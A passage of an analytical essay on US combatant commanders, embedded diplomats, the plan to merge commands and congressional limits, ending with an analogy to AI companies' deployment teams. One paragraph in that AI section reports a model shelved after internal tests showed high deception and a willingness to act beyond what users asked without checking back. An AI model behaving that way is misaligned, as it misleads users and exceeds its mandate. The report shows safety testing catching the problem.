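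Officers seem to have cared more about rank than about the title. In 2001 Rumsfeld's staff considered putting a three-star officer in charge of Southern Command. According to Drea and colleagues, the Army, the Marine Corps and Southern Command replied that only a four-star commander could deal effectively with Latin American military leaders, and the command kept its four stars. The military had its own reasons to protect a top job, so this is weak evidence about what Latin American generals thought. Rumsfeld's file contains no similar defence of the title, but his office had not asked the regional commanders for their views.

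## Attempts to change the structure, from political advisers to fewer commands

Rumsfeld changed the commanders' title. Other reformers have tried to change who works in a commander's headquarters, who has authority over him in his region, and how many commanders there are. The reforms that went ahead mostly put diplomats inside the commands. Nobody has adopted the proposals to put a civilian above the commanders. The latest plan is to merge commands, and the officials behind it gave mainly military reasons.

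### Diplomats on the commander's staff

The State Department has long lent senior commanders a political adviser, or POLAD. Robert Murphy did this job for Eisenhower during the Second World War. A political adviser tells the commander how a government is likely to react to an exercise or a new base, prepares him for meetings with presidents, and knows whom to call at the State Department. But the adviser works for the commander and cannot block his decisions.

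An adviser who thinks the commander is making a mistake can warn his colleagues in Washington. If he does it often, the commander will stop telling him things, and he will have nothing left to report. Others may also come to identify him with the commander. Senators who were angry with Zinni over Iraq retaliated by blocking the nomination of his adviser, Larry Pope, as an ambassador.

After the attacks of September 2001, the regional commands added joint interagency coordination groups, in which officials from departments such as State, Treasury and Justice sat with military planners. The groups worked mainly on terrorism at first. Their members could share information and give advice but could not commit their departments to anything, and the commander could not give those departments orders. The departments and the command gave up little by taking part, and either could ignore the group.

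Cooperation has gone better at a task force in Key West, Florida, that tracks drug smugglers for Southern Command. The Navy can find a smuggler's boat, but it needs the Coast Guard, which has the legal power to make arrests. The military therefore had a practical reason to listen to another agency. That reason did not apply to the boat strikes that began in September 2025, because forces that destroy a boat do not need anyone to arrest its crew.

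### Africa Command's civilian deputy

George W. Bush announced Africa Command in February 2007. It began work that October as part of European Command and became independent a year later. Its planners wanted it to concentrate on preventing wars and to keep its programmes in line with American diplomacy. They gave the commander a military deputy for operations and a senior diplomat as deputy for civil-military work. Mary Carlin Yates, a former ambassador to Ghana, was the first to hold the civil-military post. She could supervise staff and programmes, but as a civilian she could not command forces.

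Early planners hoped that people from other agencies would make up as much as a quarter of the headquarters staff. In June 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted 27, about 2% of the total. The reform was supposed to make up for the weakness of the civilian agencies, but the State Department was short of mid-level diplomats for its own embassies and had few to lend.

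The design did little to reassure African governments either. Several objected to the new command, and only Liberia publicly offered to host its headquarters, which stayed in Stuttgart, Germany. The command was meant to prevent wars, but in March 2011 it directed the initial American air strikes on Libya until NATO took over. The White House had decided on the strikes, so they provide little evidence about whether the civilian deputy was useful in ordinary years.

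Southern Command tried something similar in 2008, when it reorganised its headquarters around cooperation with civilian agencies and appointed a civilian deputy. After the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, the command had to run a relief operation with more than 20,000 troops. The Government Accountability Office found that the command worked well with other agencies but that its new structure could not handle an operation of that size. The command went back to a conventional military staff during the relief effort. This supports Schwartz's complaint that the civilian role had distracted the commands from operations, although Southern Command might have coped if it had planned better to bring in extra staff.

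### Do diplomats restrain a command or extend its reach?

A diplomat inside a command can do both, and the example based on Feaver's theory helps to show how. In that example, a commander made an unauthorised promise because it was worth 10 to him and the expected punishment was only 6, since discovery was unlikely.

Now suppose he has a diplomat on his staff, which doubles the chance of discovery. The expected punishment rises to 12, which should be enough on its own to stop him. But the diplomat also knows the foreign minister and can help the commander get more in return for his promise. That raises the promise's value to him to 14, so he makes it anyway.

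Diplomats can also restrain a commander by changing what he wants to do. When Butler was the civilian deputy at European Command, he had the military build its country plans around the embassies' strategies. That probably prevented some programmes that ambassadors would have disliked. It also made it easier for the command to expand programmes that ambassadors liked, so it could have increased both their control and the command's workload.

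Most of the diplomats known to have stopped the military from doing something worked outside it. Crocker had his own embassy and aid office in Iraq, and could refuse to hand over their work. The ambassador in Africa who suspended an official's clearance did not need the commander's agreement. Under Section 333, the State Department can withhold its concurrence from a training programme. A political adviser or civilian deputy has none of these powers unless someone in Washington is willing to use them on his behalf.

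Researchers could test this using Africa Command, because the American embassies in Africa stayed the same when the military headquarters they dealt with changed. They could check whether ambassadors heard about military programmes sooner under Africa Command, after 2008, than under European Command. They could also check how often a programme changed after an ambassador objected.

### Proposals to put a civilian in charge

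Christopher Lamb, a researcher at the National Defense University, and Edward Marks, a retired ambassador, wanted to give civilians authority rather than a seat on the commander's staff. In *Chief of Mission Authority as a Model for National Security Integration* (2010), they argued that only the President can give orders to several departments at once, and he has little time to do it. He already delegates some of that power to ambassadors, each for one country. Lamb and Marks proposed that Congress let him delegate it for particular missions too. A "mission manager" would lead a small team from several departments and could direct those departments' work on a problem such as the spread of nuclear weapons.

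Their managers would have handled a problem across borders, which no ambassador can do. But an ambassador's authority does not cover the regional commander's forces, and a mission manager with the same limit would face the same difficulty. Without that limit, the manager would be giving orders to a general in the middle of an operation, which Congress and the military would be much less likely to accept.

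Other reformers wanted to organise by region. In 2008 Caudill, Leonard and Thresher, students at the Joint Forces Staff College, wanted the State Department to lead the other agencies and to have the standing to deal with the commands. Pope's plan went further, proposing a regional headquarters under the State Department whose civilian chief would have had authority over both the embassies and the combatant command.

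A regional chief could settle a dispute over an exercise without taking it to the White House. But a chief who directed both the forces and the policy for a whole region would be closer to a Roman proconsul than any of today's commanders. Lord thought the two worst American proconsuls were civilians, so appointing a diplomat would not remove the danger. The danger would depend on how closely the President and Congress watched the chief.

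Like the civilian posts at Africa Command, these proposals also required the State Department to have spare staff. The department has since lost a large share of its most senior diplomats and would struggle to staff several regional headquarters as well as its embassies.

### The plan to cut eleven commands to eight

Hegseth began in 2025 by ordering a cut of at least 20% in four-star posts and a realignment of the Unified Command Plan. He called the policy "less generals, more GIs" and suggested that many of the cuts would come from merging combatant commands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Orders 20% Cut in 4-Star Generals and Admirals*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *This Week in DOD* reported that he expected the realignment to be the most comprehensive review since Goldwater-Nichols.

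The Joint Staff, which works for Caine, considered about two dozen arrangements. By December 2025 it had a preferred one, which five people familiar with it described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plan calls for major power shifts within U.S. military* (2025):

| Existing commands | Under the plan |
|---|---|
| Central, European and Africa Commands | All three placed under a new International Command |
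| Northern and Southern Commands | Realigned under a new Americas Command |
| Pacific, Space, Cyber, Special Operations, Strategic and Transportation Commands | No change |

Caine was also going to show Hegseth at least two other options. One would have put all the regional commands under a single Operational Command and headquarters such as Transportation Command under a Support Command. Planners had looked at organising the military by land, sea, air, space and cyberspace instead of by region, but few people outside the Space Force liked the idea.

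They had also considered a Joint Task Force War at the Pentagon, which would plan in peacetime and could take control of forces anywhere once a conflict started. The task force did badly in exercises. Senior officers worried that it would lack the commands' regional expertise and relationships, and one official said that even very good people at the Pentagon would not have a "fingertip feel" for a region. Officers involved with Cambone's plan for three regional commands had raised much the same objection in 2001. The military thus defends the existing commands by treating their ties with foreign governments as one of their main strengths, which is close to what Priest had said.

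The people behind the plan wanted faster decisions. A senior defence official told the newspaper that the way the military commands its troops had suffered from "decay". The plan also suited the administration's aim of moving resources from Europe and the Middle East to the Americas. None of the reasons officials gave concerned the balance between commanders and ambassadors.

### What Congress required

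Some members of Congress were worried about a merger before the plan took shape. In April 2025, Ryan's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2025) proposed to ban the use of certain defence funds to merge or abolish Northern and Southern Commands. By December, members of both Armed Services Committees were annoyed that the Pentagon had told them so little.

Until then, Congress had no right to advance notice of such changes. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the President has to notify Congress within 60 days after creating a command or significantly revising one, except during hostilities. Under the defence policy act for 2026, the Pentagon has to give Congress a detailed plan, including the likely costs and the effects on alliances, and then wait at least 60 days before spending money on the change. According to House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Highlights*,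 the rule covers significant changes to a regional command's missions, responsibilities, forces or property, and to its commander's rank. It would therefore apply to placing Central Command under another headquarters and giving it to a three-star general.

The rule delays a merger but does not forbid one. To stop the Pentagon's plan, Congress would have to pass another law, which the President could veto.

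Two other provisions of the same act make commanders easier to watch. The Defense Secretary must explain to Congress in detail why he has relieved a combatant commander early, and the act withholds some of his funding until he hands over copies of all classified execute orders. The first provision might not have helped in a case like Holsey's, because he officially retired.

President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025 and objected to many parts of it. In the text that the U.S. Congress (2025) had agreed on, section 915 temporarily stops the Navy from closing one of its headquarters in the Pacific, and section 916 contains the rule about regional commands. In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Trump (2025) complained that section 915 restricted his control over the forces, but he did not mention section 916. He listed sections only as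 examples, so he could still raise the same objection to section 916.

In 2026 both houses considered going further. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark* would extend the limit on funds for another year. The Senate's bill would write six regional commands into law, including Africa, Central, European, Northern and Southern Commands, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The President now decides which commands exist. Under the Senate's bill, he could not abolish Southern Command without Congress's approval, though he might argue that he could still put a new headquarters above it.

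### How far the plan had gone by late 2026

The military still had eleven combatant commands in June 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). In September the Pentagon announced a twelfth, for autonomous and robotic systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included a provision in its bill that would permit it, so Congress and the Pentagon were both preparing to add a command while the plan to remove three had not been carried out. Cooper was still briefing the President as head of Central Command at the end of October, and no merger of regional commands is known to have taken effect by early December.

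The war with Iran may have contributed to the delay. It began ten weeks after the act became law, and demoting Central Command would have been awkward while it was running the largest American war in years. But neither Hegseth nor Caine has publicly explained what happened to the plan.

The Pentagon reorganised its forces in the Americas one level below the combatant commands. On 5 December 2025 the Army combined several of its headquarters into a Western Hemisphere Command under a four-star general, Joseph Ryan. The new command serves as the Army headquarters for both Northern and Southern Command, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army activates Western Hemisphere Command in historic transition ceremony* (2025). The two combatant commands still have separate commanders.

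On 4 August 2026, General Francis Donovan, who had taken over Southern Command, activated Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere. *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere* (Peralta, 2026) reported that the task force absorbed the operation whose strikes on alleged drug boats had killed more than 200 people. *SOUTHCOM Builds a Standing Anti-Cartel Command for Latin America* (Cruz, 2026) explained that, despite its name, the task force belongs to Southern Command, and Mexico stays under Northern Command. The military has therefore kept the boundary between the two commands, which a merger would have removed, even though drug smugglers constantly cross it.

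The task force could make Southern Command more influential without any merger. It is to work with the 18 countries of the Americas Counter Cartel Coalition on intelligence, training and stopping smugglers at sea, according to U.S. Southern Command (2026). An ambassador, by contrast, can speak for the United States in only one of those countries. The task force is also permanent, so its partners will have a reason to keep dealing with the same American headquarters.

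Its first commander, Major General Kevin Jarrard, had just led the military's part of a State Department-led relief effort after earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026. The command promised a "whole-of-government" approach for the task force too, but its announcement gave no diplomat a specific role.

Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Peralta that the changes were organisational and did not point to an imminent attack on Cuba or anywhere else. He thought the military was adjusting to an administration that had made the Americas a priority. An Army spokesman had justified the changes by comparing the region's problems to those of the Cold War. Cancian, who remembered the Cuban Missile Crisis, found the comparison exaggerated.

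### Would fewer commands mean larger proconsuls?

A merger would simplify some things for civilians. The Defense Secretary would supervise eight combatant commanders instead of eleven and could give each more attention. An Americas Command would also cover nearly the same countries as the State Department bureau that handles Canada, Mexico, Central and South America and the Caribbean. Neither the commander nor the assistant secretary could then blame a problem on someone else's region.

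International Command would fit much less well. It would deal with four of the State Department's six regional bureaus, the same number that Zinni complained about. Its region would have 116 ambassador posts, 65 of them vacant, as of May 2026. No assistant secretary would have responsibilities that broad, so the commander's natural counterpart would be the Secretary of State.

That would make him very prominent in Washington, but he might have less influence abroad than the three commanders he replaced at the top. Zinni spent more than 70% of his time in his region, or about 255 days a year. Divided evenly, that would be almost 13 days for each of the 20 ambassador posts in Central Command's region today, but only about two for each of the 116 he would cover. He would probably leave most of the visits to the heads of Central, European and Africa Commands, who would still have their staffs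 and exercises. But they would report to him instead of directly to the Defense Secretary, and might have one star fewer. If Southern Command was right in 2001 that foreign generals care about rank, a lower rank would make some meetings harder to get.

Chuck Hagel, a former defence secretary, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that regions have different threats and needs, and that larger commands would be worse at "heading off problems before they become big problems". He assumes that the commands do useful work in peacetime, and most of the ambassadors Murray and Quainton interviewed would have accepted that. But his argument supports having enough senior people in each region, and some of them could be diplomats.

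The greater risk is that civilians would hear about fewer disagreements. In August 2026 the head of European Command formally objected to keeping forces in the Middle East, and Hegseth had to overrule him. Under the plan, one commander would have overseen both European and Central Commands and could have settled the matter himself. Hegseth might then have received a single recommendation without learning that anyone in Europe disagreed with it. He would still have received the objections from Pacific and Southern Commands.

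The officer in charge would at least have had to consider both regions, whereas a regional commander has good reason to ask for as much as he can get. But choosing between Europe and the Middle East is a foreign policy decision, and the plan would have let a general make more of those choices before any civilian saw them.

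## Whether AI deployment teams could gain power the same way

The military's division between providing forces and employing them has a rough parallel in AI companies. Staff who train and test a model, the program behind a chatbot or an automated coding tool, resemble force providers. Those who run the finished model for customers, governments or the company itself resemble force employers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a guide to safety measures that the maker of ChatGPT published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. If the parallel holds, deployment staff could gain influence that their companies never meant to give them.

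| Military | AI company |
|---|---|
| Services that recruit, train and equip forces | Staff who train and test models |
| Regional commands that direct forces | Staff who run models for customers, governments or the company |
| The President and the Secretary of Defense | The chief executive and the board |
| Foreign governments | Customers, including government agencies |
| Ambassadors | Other staff who deal with the same customers, such as sales or policy staff |

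The parallel is loose. Pacific Command lost the ships that stayed in the Middle East because a destroyer can serve only one commander at a time, but a company can run copies of one model for thousands of customers while its researchers keep using it. Deployment teams would have to compete for engineers and computing power rather than for the model itself.

The other problem with the comparison is that a regional commander decides where his ships go, while an AI company's customer usually decides what to do with a model. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Defense Department may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", within limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An OpenAI engineer who helps the department use them is more like a member of the training teams that a regional commander sends abroad than like the commander.

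### Engineers inside other organisations

AI companies call the staff they place with customers "forward deployed engineers". In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company to put more of them inside organisations with complex problems (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI owns a majority of the business (WinBuzzer, 2026). It started with more than $4 billion and was to gain about 150 engineers by buying the consulting firm Tomoro, according to Techzine. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced a similar venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) put the venture's funding at about $1.5 billion.

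Some of these engineers work with governments. Under OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department, which covers classified work, engineers with security clearances are to help the department, and cleared safety researchers are to stay involved. OpenAI keeps control of what it calls the safety stack, the layers of protection around the model, and runs the models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field.

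The companies' announcements and related news coverage describe what these engineers are supposed to do, but do not measure how much influence they have. The companies also have a commercial reason to make the engineers sound indispensable. Applying the conditions that favoured regional commanders to them is therefore reasoning by analogy.

### Do deployment teams meet the commanders' conditions?

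A lasting presence is the easiest condition for AI deployment teams to meet. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says its engineers will "support customers over the long term". One of the investors, GIC (2026), expects the venture to build and maintain AI systems for companies drawn from a network of hundreds. An insurer that rebuilds its claims department around such a system will need someone to keep the system working, and the people who built it are the obvious choice. But both ventures are only seven months old, and a customer may learn to maintain its own system.

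Deployment teams also have plenty to offer, although they may not decide who gets it. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* gives the terms of a September 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. OpenAI agreed to waive a licence fee of $15 per user per month and halve the price of usage. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year on licences. An engineer deployed at that agency might get some of the goodwill, as commanders did when they delivered aid from the State Department's budget, but could not threaten to take the discount away.

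The engineers' time is a better example of something a team might control. If each customer needed five engineers, Tomoro's 150 could serve 30 customers at once, and someone would have to choose which 30. If the team's managers make that choice, rather than OpenAI's executives, they have the kind of discretion that commanders have over exercises and training.

Engineers could also influence what a customer does with AI. Anthropic's engineers are expected to help "identify where Claude can have the most impact". Suppose a hospital asks them where to begin, and they recommend billing over patient records because billing is easier to automate. The hospital's managers make the decision, but they may never seriously consider starting with patient records. Commanders can shape policy similarly by choosing which options a president sees.

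There is less evidence on whether outsiders prefer to deal with deployment staff. An official whose software has stopped working will probably go to an on-site engineer before writing to the chief executive. But the most important negotiation on record went through the chief executive. OpenAI's Sam Altman explained the Pentagon's terms to his employees in February 2026 and announced the agreement himself a few hours later (Fortune, 2026).

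Engineers could still form relationships through day-to-day work that Altman does not have. Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, reported that OpenAI was working closely with the Pentagon's AI office to make its models available through GenAI.mil, a Defense Department service. A company could investigate whether officials there rely on particular engineers, using a method similar to Malis's study of ambassadors. If it rotated engineers on a fixed schedule, it could check whether customers bought less, or complained more, in the months when their engineer was due to leave.

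Deployment teams face strong rivals, at least outside their own companies. According to DW, the Defense Department has signed agreements with seven suppliers for its classified networks, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Anthropic's new venture competes with the largest consulting firms. A customer who dislikes one company's engineers can hire another's, whereas a foreign government has only one American regional command to deal with.

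Customers vary more in their ability to judge the engineers' advice. Brookings (2026), a Washington research institution, found that a few large agencies accounted for most of the federal government's use of AI, and recommended more support for AI literacy. An agency with little experience may find it hard to argue with a supplier's engineer, as Balfour found it hard to argue with Curzon over India. This is a guess, because Brookings studied the adoption of AI, not the influence of suppliers.

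Distance from superiors could matter for engineers who work in a customer's offices, particularly on classified projects that most of their colleagues are not allowed to see. But an AI company can watch its models more closely than the Pentagon can watch a general. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring the model's full record of work, including its written reasoning. It also describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended and can block its internal use. For the Defense Department, OpenAI runs software meant to detect uses that break the company's rules.

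These controls apply to models more than to people. They might reveal that a customer had used a model for forbidden surveillance, but they would not reveal that an engineer had told an official over lunch that the company would soon relax its rules. In Feaver's terms, the chance of discovery could be high for the misuse and low for the promise. Cleared safety researchers would learn of the promise only if somebody told them, as an alert ambassador might be told of a commander's.

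The teams that run models inside the company meet the conditions least well. Few outsiders deal with them, and their superiors work for the same organisation. They could become influential among their colleagues if research came to depend on models they controlled, but senior managers can still interrupt their work. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

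### A shelved model and a warning about cryptography

If deployment teams were as strong as the analogy implies, they should be able to get the models they want. But in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

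Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. In military terms, this was like force providers building a ship, finding it unsafe during trials, and keeping it in port.

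This is good evidence that people on the training and testing side can stop a deployment, or at least persuade executives to stop it. It is weaker evidence that deployment staff lost an argument, because they may have agreed with Jain.

The cryptography case concerns access to the government. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers found flaws in some of the codes that protect the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the flaws to the US government, had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings.

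The government wanted something from the companies that came from research rather than from running a product. The models were unreleased, so no engineer was operating them for a customer. The companies presented the contacts as their own and did not name the staff involved, so deployment staff may have helped. But the case suggests that an AI company's researchers can become important to a government without deploying anything. The Navy cannot bypass the regional commanders this way, because a new ship is of little use to a foreign government until somebody sends it there.

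As far as is known, engineers working with the Pentagon also had little to do with the revision of OpenAI's agreement with the department. Current and former employees criticised the agreement on social media, and more people began uninstalling ChatGPT. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo reported that OpenAI added wording within days against domestic surveillance using commercially acquired data. The company said the change clarified what both sides already intended. If the protests did cause the change, employees and users influenced the terms of a military contract that they had no part in carrying out.

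### No statute and no permanent post

A deployment team is much less secure than a regional command. Executives can, in principle, reassign its members, split it up or give its customers to another team within a day. A president can dismiss a commander just as fast, but the successor inherits the same staff, forces and region. Abolishing a command takes longer, as Hegseth has found with his plan to merge several of them.

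Customers can also remove a team. The dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic in February 2026 ended with the apparent cancellation of the company's federal contracts, and any relationships its engineers had built with officials did not prevent this. A commander whose forces must leave one country still has the rest of his region, whereas a team with only one customer may have no work left.

No statute like Title 10 or the Foreign Service Act defines the responsibilities of an AI deployment team or gives a rival office inside the company its own legal standing. The role of OpenAI's engineers at the Defense Department depends on a contract, which OpenAI could end if the department broke the terms.

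The lack of a statute makes a team easier to restrain, but it also removes some obstacles to its growth. An ambassador has a legal right to know what the commander's forces are doing in his country, while a company's safety or policy staff have only the rights that executives choose to give them. Executives who want more sales could let a successful deployment team ignore the staff's objections. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's safety staff had enough support then, but a later chief executive could withdraw that support without asking a legislature.

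The new deployment ventures might give some teams a more secure position. OpenAI controls its Deployment Company, but the outside investors will want a say in what happens to its engineers. Anthropic's venture is a standalone firm with Anthropic engineers working inside its team, so they may have to satisfy two employers, much as a defence attaché works for both the ambassador and the Pentagon. Little changed when Rumsfeld took away the commanders' grander title, which suggests that separate money and managers could do far more for a team's independence than a title would.
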